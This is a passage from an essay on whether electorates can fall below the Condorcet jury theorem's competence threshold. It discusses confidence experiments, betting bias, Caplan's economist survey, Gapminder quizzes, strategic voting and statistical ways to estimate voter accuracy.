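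Suppose that 60% of what people might recall about Australian cities points to Sydney as the capital, and that each person recalls three things at random and goes with the majority. About 65% then choose Sydney. All three considerations agree for a third of the people who choose Sydney, but for only 18% of those who choose Canberra, so the people who are wrong tend to be more confident. Thinking harder makes the error more common, since 71% choose Sydney if everyone recalls seven things instead of three. The considerations in each person's head act like a jury whose members are more often wrong than right, so the reversal occurs within individual judgments as well as in the vote.

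Koriat tested the account on students at the University of Haifa, each working alone. They judged which of two irregular lines was longer, which of two shapes had the larger area, or which of two answers to a general-knowledge question was correct, and they rated their confidence each time. Koriat deliberately included many misleading questions, meaning ones that most people get wrong. He then paired the students in his analysis and recorded how often the more confident member of each pair was right.

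| Percentage correct | Average member | More confident member | Less confident member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines, ordinary | 81.1 | 85.0 | 77.1 |
| Shapes, ordinary | 84.0 | 86.7 | 81.3 |
| General knowledge, ordinary | 80.1 | 85.6 | 74.7 |
| Lines, misleading | 25.7 | 17.1 | 34.2 |
| Shapes, misleading | 26.1 | 22.5 | 29.7 |
| General knowledge, misleading | 22.9 | 19.2 | 26.5 |

Relying on the more confident member helped on ordinary questions and hurt on misleading ones. On the misleading lines, that member was right 17% of the time, about as often as a majority of three independent people with the same average competence would be. The harm was statistically clear for lines and shapes combined, but the difference on general-knowledge questions could be chance.

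These pairs never met, and conversation might have exposed the mistakes. Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, had 40 pairs of students judge lines separately and then talk until they agreed. Talking raised their accuracy on the ordinary lines but lowered it on the misleading ones, where students working alone had been right only 33% of the time. When pairs settled on a wrong answer to a misleading question, talking also raised their average confidence from 72% to 80%. A second experiment found the same pattern with geography questions, such as whether Lima lies west of Miami (it lies to the east).

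Discussion does correct errors if somebody can prove the right answer. Koriat cites experiments by Trouche and colleagues on reasoning problems, in which people gave up wrong answers when they heard a good argument, however confident they had been. A person who has solved a logic puzzle can usually show the others where they went wrong. Nobody in Koriat's experiments could do that, because they were comparing crooked lines without a measuring tool. Many political questions look more like the line comparisons. For example, no voter can demonstrate what a new bypass will do to traffic in ten years.

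### Does betting money on the answer help?

Students have little reason to try hard at judging lines, and people with money at stake might reconsider their first answer. Betting on American football is one way to test this. Bookmakers handicap the stronger team with a point spread. If the spread is seven points, a bet on the favourite wins only if the team wins by more than seven. Bettors have to judge whether the favourite will win by enough, which is harder than judging whether it will win.

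In *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011) ran a season-long experiment in which fans bet more than $20,000 on professional games. The point spreads put favourites at a disadvantage, so underdogs were the better bet. Fans still chose favourites more often, even when they knew about the disadvantage, and this bias grew over the season as they gained experience. Simmons and colleagues suggest that fans explained their wins and losses in ways that reinforced their reliance on intuition.

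On the blog Data Colada, Simmons traces the mistake to a bettor's first impression, which is about who will win the game, regardless of the spread. That team is usually the favourite, and people rarely talk themselves out of their first impression. Expertise in related subjects helps little. According to Data Colada, when Simmons's colleagues at the Wharton business school entered a prediction contest, every one of them picked significantly more favourites than underdogs.

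Bettors in real markets show the same lean, and a larger crowd does not remove it. Shank finds in *NFL Betting Biases, Profitable Strategies, and the Wisdom of the Crowd* that the favourite's share of the bets rises as more people bet on a game. The extra bettors may be more casual fans, in which case their lower competence would explain the increase, much as Condorcet feared for large assemblies.

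A lean towards favourites makes fans do worse than a coin toss when the spreads are moved against favourites. With ordinary spreads, favourites beat the spread no more often than underdogs do, so a fan who always picks the favourite does about as well as a coin toss. Suppose instead that favourites beat the altered spread in 40% of games, and each fan picks the favourite 70% of the time, whatever the game. A single fan is then right 46% of the time. The majority of a large crowd picks the favourite in every game, so it is right only 40% of the time.

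Simmons and colleagues found that the bias disappeared when fans estimated the difference in points between the two teams and the researchers compared those estimates with the spread. The resulting predictions were also more accurate. The fans evidently had the knowledge they needed, but the choice between two teams let them answer an easier question instead. Most referendums offer the same kind of choice. A voter who has to decide whether a tax will raise "enough" money can answer by judging whether the tax sounds like a good idea, which is harder to do if the question is how many millions it will raise.

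The fans also had a stronger incentive to be right than voters do. A bettor loses money by being wrong, whereas one voter's mistake almost never changes the result. The economist Bryan Caplan bases his theory of "rational irrationality" on this difference.

### How rare are misleading questions?

Koriat chose many of his questions because people get them wrong, and Simmons and colleagues used point spreads that made a known bias lead people to the wrong choice. These choices suited experiments meant to show what happens when intuition fails. But the experiments can't show how often it fails, and a critic can fairly object that anyone who looks for trick questions will find some.

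Questions drawn at random give a better estimate. In one part of Koriat's 2012 study, 60 students compared the areas and populations of European countries. Each task used 90 random pairs from a complete list of 45 countries. The students were right about 78% of the time on area and 80% on population. Earlier experiments by other psychologists had similar results. Koriat (2018), in *When Reality Is Out of Focus*, cites three in which people were right 72% to 76% of the time on representative questions, but only 53% to 63% of the time on questions the experimenters had picked informally.

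This is good news for majorities, since people who have adapted to their surroundings usually have clues that point the right way. But an average doesn't reveal how many of the questions are misleading. If people are right 79% of the time overall, anything up to 42% of the questions could still be misleading. (The upper limit applies if people are always right on the other questions and only just below one half on the misleading ones.)

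Some of the results give a better idea of how common misleading questions are. On nine of the random pairs of countries for area and eight for population, the students who were wrong were more confident than those who were right. That pattern is typical of misleading questions, but it is only an indirect sign of them. Koriat also reports three experiments in which students predicted which of two preferences, beliefs or attitudes most other people would choose. He had not looked for misleading questions for these experiments, yet most students predicted wrongly on 18 of the 170 questions.

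Both figures are about one question in ten. They come from students in one country answering questions about geography and other people's opinions, so they are a poor guide to the rate in politics. Nobody can properly repeat the exercise for political questions, because there is no complete list of them to sample from.

### Which questions reach a vote?

Even if misleading questions are rare in general, they may be common on ballots. Suppose a government faces 1,000 questions, and most people would be right about 900 of them and wrong about the other 100, which are misleading. If officials settle 95% of the ordinary questions without a vote, but only half of the misleading ones, then 45 ordinary questions and 50 misleading ones go to the voters. The majority would be wrong in most referendums, even though it would be right about 90% of all the questions.

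When experimenters picked quiz questions informally, perhaps because they wanted challenging ones, people's accuracy was 13 to 19 percentage points lower than with representative sampling, but still above one half. Koriat remarks that it is easy to collect questions on which people do about as well as a coin toss, but hard to collect many on which they reliably do worse. Choosing questions for their difficulty thus tends to lower voters' accuracy to one half but no further. To push it below one half, the selection has to favour questions that mislead.

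It's not obvious that misleading questions are especially likely to go to a vote. A question usually goes to a vote because people disagree about it, and misleading questions need not cause much disagreement. Koriat gave 120 students 138 questions and analysed the answers to 124 of them, half of which were misleading. The students were right on 69% of the ordinary questions and 31% of the misleading ones, but their average confidence was 70% on both. If people can't tell the difference, they have no more reason to demand a vote on a misleading question than on an ordinary one, and may well not demand a vote on either.

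Somebody who knows the voters' bias can more effectively select questions that mislead them. A bookmaker who expects fans to favour the stronger team can set the spread to exploit that, and a politician who expects voters to favour whatever sounds tough on crime can propose a tough-sounding measure that works badly. Quiz experiments can't show how often this happens, but the share of misleading questions on a ballot depends partly on who writes it, and could be well above one in ten.

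### Truths that are hard to believe

Voters can also be wrong without any bias, if the truth is so specific that a sensible person would not believe it on the available evidence.

Suppose that one of ten factories has poisoned a river, and that each is equally likely to be guilty. Every citizen has an independent clue, which points to the guilty factory with probability 0.4 and to each of the other nine with probability 1/15. These are good clues. If 1,000 citizens each vote for the factory their clue points to, about 400 will name the guilty one and about 67 will name each of the others.

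Now suppose the ballot is about factory 7 alone, and citizens vote yes if they think it is more likely than not to be guilty. Even a citizen whose clue points to factory 7 should put the chance of its guilt at only 40%, so everyone votes no. If factory 7 is guilty, every voter is wrong, although all have reasoned correctly from good evidence.

Averaged over all ten factories, the same citizens have an excellent record, because a no is right nine times out of ten. But the jury theorem requires more than a good average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, using a court as its example, that the version allowing for common causes can require judges to do better than a coin toss both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. The citizens meet this requirement only when factory 7 is innocent.

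This case is closely related to the bridge ballot and to Estlund's objection to the jury theorem, often called the disjunction problem. A specific accusation may rarely reach a ballot without public evidence behind it, but that evidence helps enough only if it is strong. If it raises the chance that factory 7 is guilty to one in five, only the citizens whose clues point to factory 7 vote yes, and they are 40% of the electorate. The rest join them only once public evidence puts the chance above about 61%. Below that, a large majority acquits factory 7 even when it is guilty.

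The citizens could do better if they sometimes voted against what they think most likely. Suppose everyone whose clue points to factory 7 votes yes, and everyone else votes yes with probability 0.3. The yes vote is then about 58% if factory 7 is guilty and 35% if it is innocent, so in a large electorate the majority is almost certain to be right in both cases. Voters who think about how their votes combine can use information that is lost when each of them votes their honest opinion.

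### When informed voters choose the worse option

In what economists call strategic voting, people choose their votes by considering what will happen if their own vote decides the result, because their vote doesn't matter otherwise. This reasoning can lead a person to vote against her own opinion or not to vote.

*Aggregating Information by Voting* (McMurray 2013) models an election in which all citizens want the same outcome, but some are better informed than others. Since most votes go to the better policy, a mistaken vote is more likely to change the result than a correct one. Poorly informed citizens therefore do best to abstain and leave the decision to the others. Feddersen and Pesendorfer, who first described this effect, called it the swing voter's curse. It does no harm in McMurray's model, since the citizens who abstain are the ones who should, and a large electorate almost certainly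 picks the better policy.

A bad voting rule can spoil this. Feddersen and Pesendorfer also studied juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote then matters only if all the others vote to convict, so a juror with doubts may vote to convict too, reasoning that eleven other people are unlikely to be mistaken. But the others reason the same way, so their votes are weaker evidence than they seem.

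Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely, each of 12 jurors has a private impression that is right 80% of the time, and the jurors consider wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad. In one equilibrium (a pattern of voting in which no juror would gain by changing only their own strategy), jurors who think the defendant is innocent vote to convict 81% of the time. The jury convicts 14% of innocent defendants and acquits 37% of guilty ones. It is right about 74% of the time, which is worse than the 80% one juror would achieve alone.

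That jury still does better than a coin toss. Rational voters can do far worse when a policy has winners and losers, a case the economists Ali, Mihm and Siga have analysed.

Five people vote on a reform that will give three of them $1,000 each and cost the other two $1,000 each. We can call the reform the better option because it benefits a majority and the gains exceed the losses. Each of the three winners has a 10% chance of finding out before the vote that she will win. Nobody else learns anything. A voter who learns nothing has a 57% chance of being a winner, so based only on her own information, she should favour the reform. If everyone voted on their own information, the reform would pass unanimously.

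But suppose she expects the others to vote yes only if they know they will win. Her vote then decides the result only if exactly two of the other four vote yes. Those two must be winners, which leaves one winning place for the three remaining people, including her. So when her vote matters, she has only a one-in-three chance of winning from the reform, and she votes no.

Every voter without news reasons the same way, so this is an equilibrium. The reform passes only if all three winners find out in advance, which happens one time in a thousand. The suspicion gets worse in a larger electorate. With 101 voters and 51 winners, a voter without news has only a one in 51 chance of gaining if her vote is decisive. Because competence depends on how people vote rather than what they privately believe, these voters' competence is far below one half, even though each one's own information favours the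 reform.

The same five-person example has another equilibrium, in which everyone without news votes yes. The reform then passes five to nothing, and no single voter can change the result by voting no. So the example shows only that rational voters can reject a reform that would benefit most of them.

It is doubtful that real voters reason like this. McMurray notes the common objection that people seem unaware of the chance that their vote will be decisive. He cites laboratory experiments in which voters behaved strategically, and one with a very simple set-up in which they did not. Voters might still reach the same result without any calculation if they distrust a reform simply because other people are keen on it.

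## Have electorates been shown to fall below the threshold?

Surveys have found many questions that most of the public gets wrong, including some on which people do worse than they would by guessing, so electorates can fall below the threshold on particular questions. But we don't know how often they do so when they vote, because nobody has measured voters' competence on a representative set of the questions that electorates decide.

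### The public and the economists

The most widely debated evidence comes from the Survey of Americans and Economists on the Economy, a 1996 telephone survey. Interviewers asked the same questions of 1,510 randomly chosen Americans and 250 economists with doctorates who specialised in domestic economic policy. Caplan's *Sociotropes, Systematic Bias, and Political Failure* compared the two groups' answers to 37 of the questions.

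Eighteen of these named a possible reason why the economy was not doing better. Respondents could call it a major reason (2 points), a minor reason (1 point) or not a reason (0 points). The table gives the average scores for seven of these reasons. The last column shows the gap between the two groups that remained after Caplan adjusted for differences in their circumstances and politics.

| Possible reason | Public | Economists | Gap | Gap after adjustment |
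|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too much foreign aid | 1.53 | 0.14 | 1.39 | 1.12 |
| Companies sending jobs overseas | 1.59 | 0.48 | 1.11 | 0.80 |
| Business profits too high | 1.27 | 0.18 | 1.09 | 0.93 |
| Too many immigrants | 1.23 | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0.70 |
| Technology displacing workers | 1.26 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Taxes too high | 1.50 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Inadequate education and job training | 1.56 | 1.61 | −0.05 | −0.06 |

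Economists might differ from the public for reasons other than knowledge. They are richer than most people and have safer jobs, and critics suspect them of an ideological attachment to free markets. Caplan therefore used regression to estimate the difference between economists' answers and those of other people with the same income, job security, education, party, ideology, age, race and sex. The difference was still statistically significant on 31 of the 37 questions. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, he adds that adjusting for party and ideology slightly widens the gap, because the typical economist is a moderate Democrat.

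The adjusted figures depend heavily on the statistical model. Caplan (2001), in *What Makes People Think like Economists?*, reports that 95% of the economists were men, all had postgraduate training, and most had household incomes near the top of the scale. Few members of the public resembled them in all these ways, so the adjustment has to extrapolate from the ordinary people in the sample, assuming that each extra step of schooling or income has the same effect.

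The public includes people who never vote, but this seems to matter little here because registered voters gave almost the same answers as everyone else. After Caplan controlled for other differences, registration had a significant effect on one of 37 questions, fewer than the two or so expected by chance.

Chicago Booth's *Economists versus everyone else* describes a similar gap after 1996. In a comparison by Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales, the public and a panel of 41 senior economists differed by an average of 35 percentage points over 19 questions. About three quarters of the public said that a "Buy American" policy is good for manufacturing employment, compared with 11% of the economists. If the economists are right, the public's competence on that question is about 0.25, far below the threshold.

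### Are economists the right standard?

These comparisons depend on the economists being right. Farrell, Mercier and Schwartzberg (2022) point out in *Analytical Democratic Theory* that Caplan treats economists' beliefs as a reasonable stand-in for the truth. Caplan replies that when experts and laypeople disagree, the experts are probably right, and that anyone who suspects them of a particular bias can adjust for it. But Caplan (2008) also concedes in *Majorities Against Utility* that many economists supported New Deal policies that economists now consider badly misguided.

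Some beliefs can be checked without asking an economist. In one survey that Caplan cites, 41% of Americans named foreign aid as one of the two largest areas of the federal budget, while only 14% named Social Security, which is one of the largest. One of the 1996 questions asked whether the average American's standard of living would rise over the next five years. Most of the economists expected a rise, while slightly more of the public expected a fall than a rise, and American incomes did go up. One forecast made during a boom is weak evidence, though, and some of the other questions can't be settled by a forecast. Whether executives are paid "too much", for example, is partly a matter of fairness.

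I find a different objection more damaging to the claim that voters are below the threshold.

*Voter rationality and democratic government* (2008) argues that Caplan should test whether the public supports harmful policies, not how far its views differ from those of economists. According to the article, the biases disappear by that standard because American voters favour free trade.

The 1996 survey partly supports this. Seven questions asked whether some change was good or bad for the economy, the country or jobs. The table shows the percentage who answered favourably minus the percentage who answered unfavourably, calculated from the average scores.

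| Change | Public | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| More technology in the workplace | +57 | +98 |
| More women in the workforce | +47 | +73 |
| Tax cuts | +46 | +4 |
| Trade agreements, effect on the economy | +33 | +87 |
| Technology, foreign competition and downsizing, over 20 years | +15 | +92 |
| Trade agreements, effect on jobs | −36 | +46 |
| Recent downsizing of large corporations | −38 | +40 |

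On five of the seven questions, the public leaned the same way as the economists, though often much less strongly. People tended to think trade agreements were good for the economy but bad for jobs, so a referendum on one might depend on which effect the campaign focused on.

Caplan accepts that a mild bias need not change a yes-or-no decision. If voters are slightly too willing to go to war but peace is clearly the better option, they will still choose peace. Bias does more damage when voters influence an amount, such as a tariff rate, because any shift in average opinion can change the result. Voters could produce a bad tariff even if they would get every yes-or-no question right, so bad tariffs alone are not evidence that the electorate is below the threshold.

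In Bet On It's *A Deeper Look at Economic Bias*, Caplan compared how the public and economists rated the 18 possible reasons for the economy's problems and found a correlation of 0.30. The two groups thus agreed weakly about which problems were more serious, so the public's opinions are not simply the reverse of the economists' either.

### Why voters might share the same mistakes

Caplan's theory of rational irrationality starts from the premise that a mistaken vote costs the voter very little. If a bad policy would cost a voter $1,000, and her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the result, supporting the policy by mistake costs her, on average, a hundredth of a cent. If she enjoys believing in the policy, she has almost no practical reason to question it. Caplan compares such beliefs to pollution, which becomes unpleasant when millions of people each add a barely noticeable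 amount.

He argues that ignorance alone would leave people unsure of their opinions, whereas voters are often confident and get angry when someone contradicts them. He also thinks public spirit can make matters worse. Selfish voters who misunderstood a rise in oil prices would still disagree about price controls, because some of them would profit from high prices. Voters who shared the misunderstanding but wanted only what was best for the country would all make the same mistake.

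Overcoming Bias' *Are The Big Four Econ Errors Biases?* offers the simpler explanation that people make similar mistakes because they don't know much economics. Caplan's figures are compatible with this. With other characteristics held equal, 69% of the least educated respondents called immigration a major economic problem, compared with 26% of the most educated.

A majority is equally wrong under either explanation, since the votes lean the same way. But the remedy depends on the explanation, because people who are merely ignorant should be easier to teach than people who enjoy their mistakes. The football fans who kept betting real money on favourites show that a shared mistake can survive even when it is expensive.

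### Scores worse than random guessing

Gapminder, a Swedish foundation that tries to correct misconceptions about the world, tests people on published statistics, so its results don't depend on expert opinion. Gapminder (2017) gave about 12,000 people in 14 rich countries a test of 12 questions, each with three options. Random guessing would produce four correct answers on average, but the respondents averaged 2.2, and only 10% did better than random. About 15% got every question wrong, which would happen to fewer than 1% of people guessing at random.

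Gapminder's *Sustainable Development Misconceptions Study 2020* (2020) found a similar result in four Nordic countries and the United Kingdom. Respondents answered an average of 3.2 out of 18 questions correctly, when guessing would give six. Living Geography's *Refugee Misconception Study* (2023) quotes an average of 2.1 correct answers on a nine-question test about refugees, given in seven countries in 2023.

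In the two larger tests, people answered correctly about 18% of the time. That is below the one third expected from random guessing, so a large plurality vote on a typical Gapminder question would choose a wrong answer.

But Gapminder looks for questions that people get wrong. It dropped a thirteenth question, about climate experts' forecasts, from the 2017 results because 87% of respondents knew the answer. Including it would raise the average success rate from 18% to about 24%, still well below one third.

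The answer options probably lower the scores as well. In the 2020 test, 16 of the 18 questions had answers that ran in order from low to high, and the correct answer was always at one end. Someone who knew nothing and cautiously chose the middle answer half the time would get only 25% of these right. Caution alone would bring the score down to 18% only if people chose the middle answer 64% of the time. Caution may therefore explain part of the shortfall, but false beliefs probably explain much of it too.

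Such beliefs can change. When Gapminder retested the Swedish public, the share who answered a vaccination question correctly had risen from 8% to 27%, and people did better than chance on questions about poverty trends. Of those who answered correctly, 46% said they had learned the answer from Gapminder or from the Rosling family, who founded it.

None of these quizzes was about a question on a ballot. The 2016 British referendum on leaving the European Union is a closer case. Cardiff University's *Not so Ignorant After All* (2020) cites a survey in which neither Leave nor Remain voters knew much about the EU, and voters did worse than chance on some questions. These people had voted on the subject after a long campaign, so their mistakes are harder to dismiss as trivia. Even so, the survey can't show whether the majority chose wrongly, because people also disagreed about how much national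 sovereignty is worth, and there is no agreed right answer to compare the result with.

### Belief, guesswork and party loyalty

A wrong answer in a survey need not reflect a firm belief. To investigate this, a 2000 study by James Kuklinski and colleagues asked Illinois residents about welfare, including how many families received it and how much of the federal budget it took up, and how confident they were in their answers. Most people were wrong, usually overestimating how large or generous welfare was, and those with the least accurate beliefs tended to be the most confident. Koriat's students showed the same pattern on misleading questions.

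More recent work by Matthew Graham suggests otherwise. He interviewed the same people more than once and found that those who endorsed a falsehood were usually less certain than those who gave the right answer, and more likely to change their answer later. Much of what looks like misinformation may therefore be guesswork.

This makes the public look less deluded, but not necessarily more competent. If voters who are guessing score below chance, their guesses must still lean towards the wrong answer, and a hesitant voter's ballot counts as much as a confident one's. Graham's result does suggest that these errors may be easier to correct, since people will probably give up a guess more readily than a conviction.

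Party loyalty can also distort survey answers. Supporters of the president's party tend to describe the economy more favourably than its opponents do. In experiments published in 2015, John Bullock and colleagues offered Americans small payments for correct answers to factual questions on which the parties usually disagree. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by more than half, and it shrank further when people could also earn money by admitting that they didn't know. Markus Prior and colleagues found in the same year that paying people, or even just asking them to answer accurately, reduced party differences in answers about the economy.

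Some people evidently know more than they tell interviewers. But if people set aside what they know to support their party in an unpaid survey, they may do the same when they vote, since nobody pays voters for accuracy either. Their unpaid answers would then be a better guide to how they vote than their paid ones.

Party loyalty also poorly explains mistakes that both sides make. Gapminder's *Misconception Studies* reports that people who wanted their country to take more refugees and people who wanted fewer were equally wrong about the facts.

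### From wrong facts to wrong votes

A French study comes closer to linking mistaken beliefs with a policy choice. After the yellow vest protests, which began over fuel taxes in 2018, the economists Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre asked a representative sample about a carbon tax whose revenue the state would divide equally among all adults. They estimated that about 70% of people would gain money, but only 14% of respondents expected to, and a large majority opposed the policy.

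If the right vote is the one that leaves a voter better off, most of these people would have voted wrongly. Opponents of the tax also tended to disregard information in its favour. Douenne and Fabre note that this could come from motivated reasoning, but also from distrust or uncertainty. A person who expects the government to keep the tax and cut the payments has a reason to oppose it, and may be right. The estimates assume that the state would carry out the policy as described.

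People can also vote well while knowing few facts. Arthur Lupia (1994) studied five competing Californian ballot measures on insurance reform and found that poorly informed voters who knew the insurance industry's position voted much like well-informed ones. The Cardiff post argues that people generally rely on knowing whom to trust, and that this often works better than trying to know everything themselves. But it adds that sensible people will end up with false beliefs if the signs of who deserves trust are misleading. Many voters who trust the same unreliable source then make the same mistake, like the economic advisers who read the same flawed figures.

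Some political scientists have tried to estimate directly how better information would change opinions. They compare people who score well on tests of political knowledge with people of similar age, income and background who score badly. Caplan considers the results compatible with his own. But he acknowledges that this method can show at most that a policy is bad given people's existing values, not that it is bad by a more objective standard.

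### Can ignorant voters still choose the right candidate?

*Individual Errors and Collective Performance* (Miller, 1994) examined how much voters' ignorance changes election results. It used interviews in which 1,989 Americans in 1984 and 1,775 in 1988 placed the presidential candidates and parties on scales for issues such as defence spending.

Averaged over 16 questions, 51% of people put the two candidates or parties in the right order, 10% reversed them, and 39% saw no difference or gave no answer. Correct answers outnumbered reversed ones on every question, so most people who ranked the two were right each time. This is good evidence that electorates are above the threshold on where candidates stand. But Caplan thinks questions about who did what are the easiest for voters. To choose a good policy, voters also need some idea of how the economy works.

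Miller then simulated a referendum and an election on each issue. In the referendum, everyone with a clear preference voted for it directly. In the election, the same people voted for the candidate they thought shared their preference. If everyone knew where the candidates stood, both votes would have the same result.

When both camps are equally well informed, mistakes shrink the majority's lead without reversing it. Suppose 60% of voters prefer higher defence spending and everyone has a 75% chance of choosing the candidate who agrees with them. The candidate who favours higher spending then gets 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 55% of the vote.

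However, a better-informed minority can win even if everyone is more often right than wrong. If 54% of voters prefer one policy and choose the candidate who supports it 70% of the time, while the other 46% choose the candidate who supports their policy 80% of the time, the majority's candidate gets 47% of the vote.

In Miller's simulations, barely 60% of voters judged the candidates correctly on the average issue, but the majority position's share of the vote differed between the referendum and the election by only 5.5 percentage points on average. The election reversed the referendum on four of the 16 issues, and in all four the majority position had won less than 55% in the referendum. On government aid to minorities in 1984, for example, the majority position won 54.3% in the referendum and 47.7% in the election, because its supporters were less well informed than its opponents. The opponents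 had lower incomes on average than the supporters.

So the majority got its way on 12 of the 16 issues, despite the voters' many mistakes. But Miller had to treat people's stated preferences as their true ones, and he acknowledges that some would want something else if they knew more. His simulations test whether voters can find a candidate who agrees with them, not whether the policy they want would work, which Caplan disputes.

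### Do the errors defeat the majority?

The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that, under suitable conditions, a democracy in which everyone votes will make better decisions than a knowledgeable few, even if most citizens are ignorant about politics. Part of her case rests on the miracle of aggregation, which fails if uninformed voters lean too far towards the wrong option, but she doubts that their errors are systematic enough to cause this.

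The philosopher Jason Brennan replies that voters' systematic errors are well documented and fatal to her argument, which he thinks could work only in highly idealised situations. Caplan likewise argues that voters' errors compound instead of cancelling. Brennan believes the average voter's competence is below one half, but he does not use the reversed jury theorem against democracy. He regards the jury theorem as a mathematical curiosity that doesn't apply to real elections, though it would support his argument if it did.

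Farrell and colleagues think both sides claim too much. They say critics of democracy rely on outdated psychology, such as the idea that correcting people usually strengthens their belief in the falsehood, which later studies found to be the exception. They also object to Landemore's suggestion that if twelve jurors are smarter than one, then 41 or 123 jurors would be smarter still. She builds on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page about diverse groups, but Hong and Page have since predicted that a larger group does not necessarily solve problems better.

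Examples of systematic error can't settle this dispute, because a majority may be wrong about foreign aid and right about most of what it votes on. The dispute depends on how often the most popular option is wrong. Results from Miller's students give a rough idea. Over 127 multiple-choice tests, the average student got 62% of the questions right, while the most popular answer was right 87% of the time. That is an error rate of about one in eight, close to the rate of about one in ten in Koriat's samples. But the students had taken a course on the subject, and no campaign had tried to mislead them.

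There is no comparable figure for elections and referendums. Caplan, Gapminder and Kuklinski measured beliefs on questions that researchers or pollsters had chosen, and Miller measured whether people knew where candidates stood. To measure an electorate's competence, researchers would have to take a representative set of past ballot questions, establish which option was correct without relying on the vote, and count how many people chose it. Establishing the correct option is the hardest step, because no one sees what the rejected option would have led to. Céline Colombo studied Swiss referendums without this step and found that about 70% of voters could give reasons for their choice, but people can have reasons for a vote and still be wrong.

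## Can a majority tell whether it is below the threshold?

Suppose a million people vote independently and 60% of them choose option A. Their competence is about 0.6 if A is correct and about 0.4 if B is correct. The count fits both cases equally well, because each voter has about a 60% chance of choosing A in either case. A million ballots are enough to estimate how far competence is from one half to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but not to tell whether it is above or below one half.

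A majority can't tell whether it is below the threshold by holding more votes. If a hundred referendums each split 60 to 40, the majority could have been right every time or wrong every time.

### What agreement between voters reveals

Comparing individual voters looks more promising, since people who are usually right should usually agree with one another. Two independent voters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If a = 2p − 1 is a voter's edge over a coin toss, then the rate at which voters 1 and 2 agree, minus the rate at which they disagree, is a₁ × a₂. Call this number c₁₂. Three voters who answer many questions give three such numbers, and from them

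a₁² = (c₁₂ × c₁₃) / c₂₃.

Suppose voters 1 and 2 agree on 66% of questions, voters 1 and 3 on 58%, and voters 2 and 3 on 54%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08, so a₁² is 0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08 = 0.64 and a₁ is either 0.8 or −0.8. The voters' competences are therefore either 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 or 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. Finding these two possibilities doesn't require knowing any correct answers, but choosing between them requires at least one, because voters who are usually wrong about yes-or-no questions can agree with one another as often as voters who are usually right.

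The same ambiguity arises in a method that A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979 for estimating doctors' error rates when several doctors had assessed the same patients and nobody knew the patients' true condition. Companies that pay many online workers to label the same pictures now use versions of it. The method provisionally treats the most common answers as correct, estimates each worker's error rate against them, uses those rates to revise the answers, and repeats until nothing changes. But swapping "right" and "wrong" throughout gives a second solution that fits the labels just as well. To choose between the two, the statistician has to make an assumption, such as that most workers do better than chance.

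That assumption is safe for pictures of cats and dogs, and an employer can check it by looking at a few of them, but whether it holds for an electorate is the question in dispute.

### When the prior decides

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing the evidence, and updates it as the evidence arrives. *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence* (Atkinson and Romeijn, 2009) applies this to a jury's verdict. It compares a jury of 10 that votes unanimously for guilt with a jury of 100 that splits 56 to 44. If all jurors have the same known competence, only the lead matters, so the divided jury, with a lead of 12, is more trustworthy than the unanimous one, with a lead of 10. Atkinson and Romeijn find this suspicious because unanimity suggests that the jurors found the case easy, while a close vote suggests that they found it hard.

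They therefore treat competence as unknown and use the vote as evidence about it. They assume at first that every competence between one half and 1 is equally likely, and find that the unanimous jury is right with probability 0.9995 and the divided one with probability 0.884.

This is a sensible improvement on the fixed-competence formula, but the prior rules out competence below one half. If the prior were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the probability of guilt would stay at 50% after any verdict.

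The general case is just as simple. Let w be the prior probability that the jurors are above one half, and let the prior have the same flat shape on both sides. After the unanimous vote, the probability that the jury is right is

w × 0.9995 + (1 − w) × 0.0005,

which is practically w. Someone who was 70% sure that the jurors were above the threshold should be 70% sure of their unanimous verdict. A unanimous vote of ten million would not raise that figure above 70%.

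### Reliably wrong voters are useful

If somebody knew which side of one half each voter was on, even very bad voters would be useful. Each vote multiplies the odds on its option by p/(1 − p), where p is now that voter's own competence. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the best way to combine independent votes is to weight each voter by log(p/(1 − p)) and choose the option with the larger total.

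| Competence | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.41 |
| 0.1 | −2.20 |

*On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Romaniega Sancho, 2021) gives an example with five voters, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60% of the time. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the better voters alone. A weighted majority, in which the three weaker voters decide the result only when the two better ones disagree, is right 92.7% of the time.

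Replacing one of the better voters with someone who is right only 10% of the time lowers the simple majority's accuracy to 63.5%. The weighted majority's accuracy stays at 92.7%, because it gives that voter a negative weight, which counts a vote for A as a vote for B. Only a voter who is right half the time contributes nothing to the weighted majority.

Mulligan concludes in *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century* that competence below one half would not prevent accurate decisions, since a planner could adopt whichever option loses the vote. That follows if the planner knows that the voters are below one half. But if a voter's competence is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, her vote is right with probability 0.5 as far as anyone can tell, so it deserves no weight.

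The planner would also have to know this for the question at hand, because competence changes with the evidence. In the earlier example, a very large majority was right only on the 40% of questions with clear evidence. Reversing every result would raise accuracy to 60%, but it would give the wrong answer to every question with clear evidence.

### Can voters correct themselves?

A voter who knew she was right less than half the time could do the planner's work herself by voting against her own opinion. But it is hard to hold an opinion while believing it is probably false. Someone who answers yes because she thinks yes is 70% likely to be correct gives herself a 70% chance of being right. If her opinions are consistent and she picks the answer she thinks likelier on each of a hundred yes-or-no questions, she must expect to get at least fifty right.

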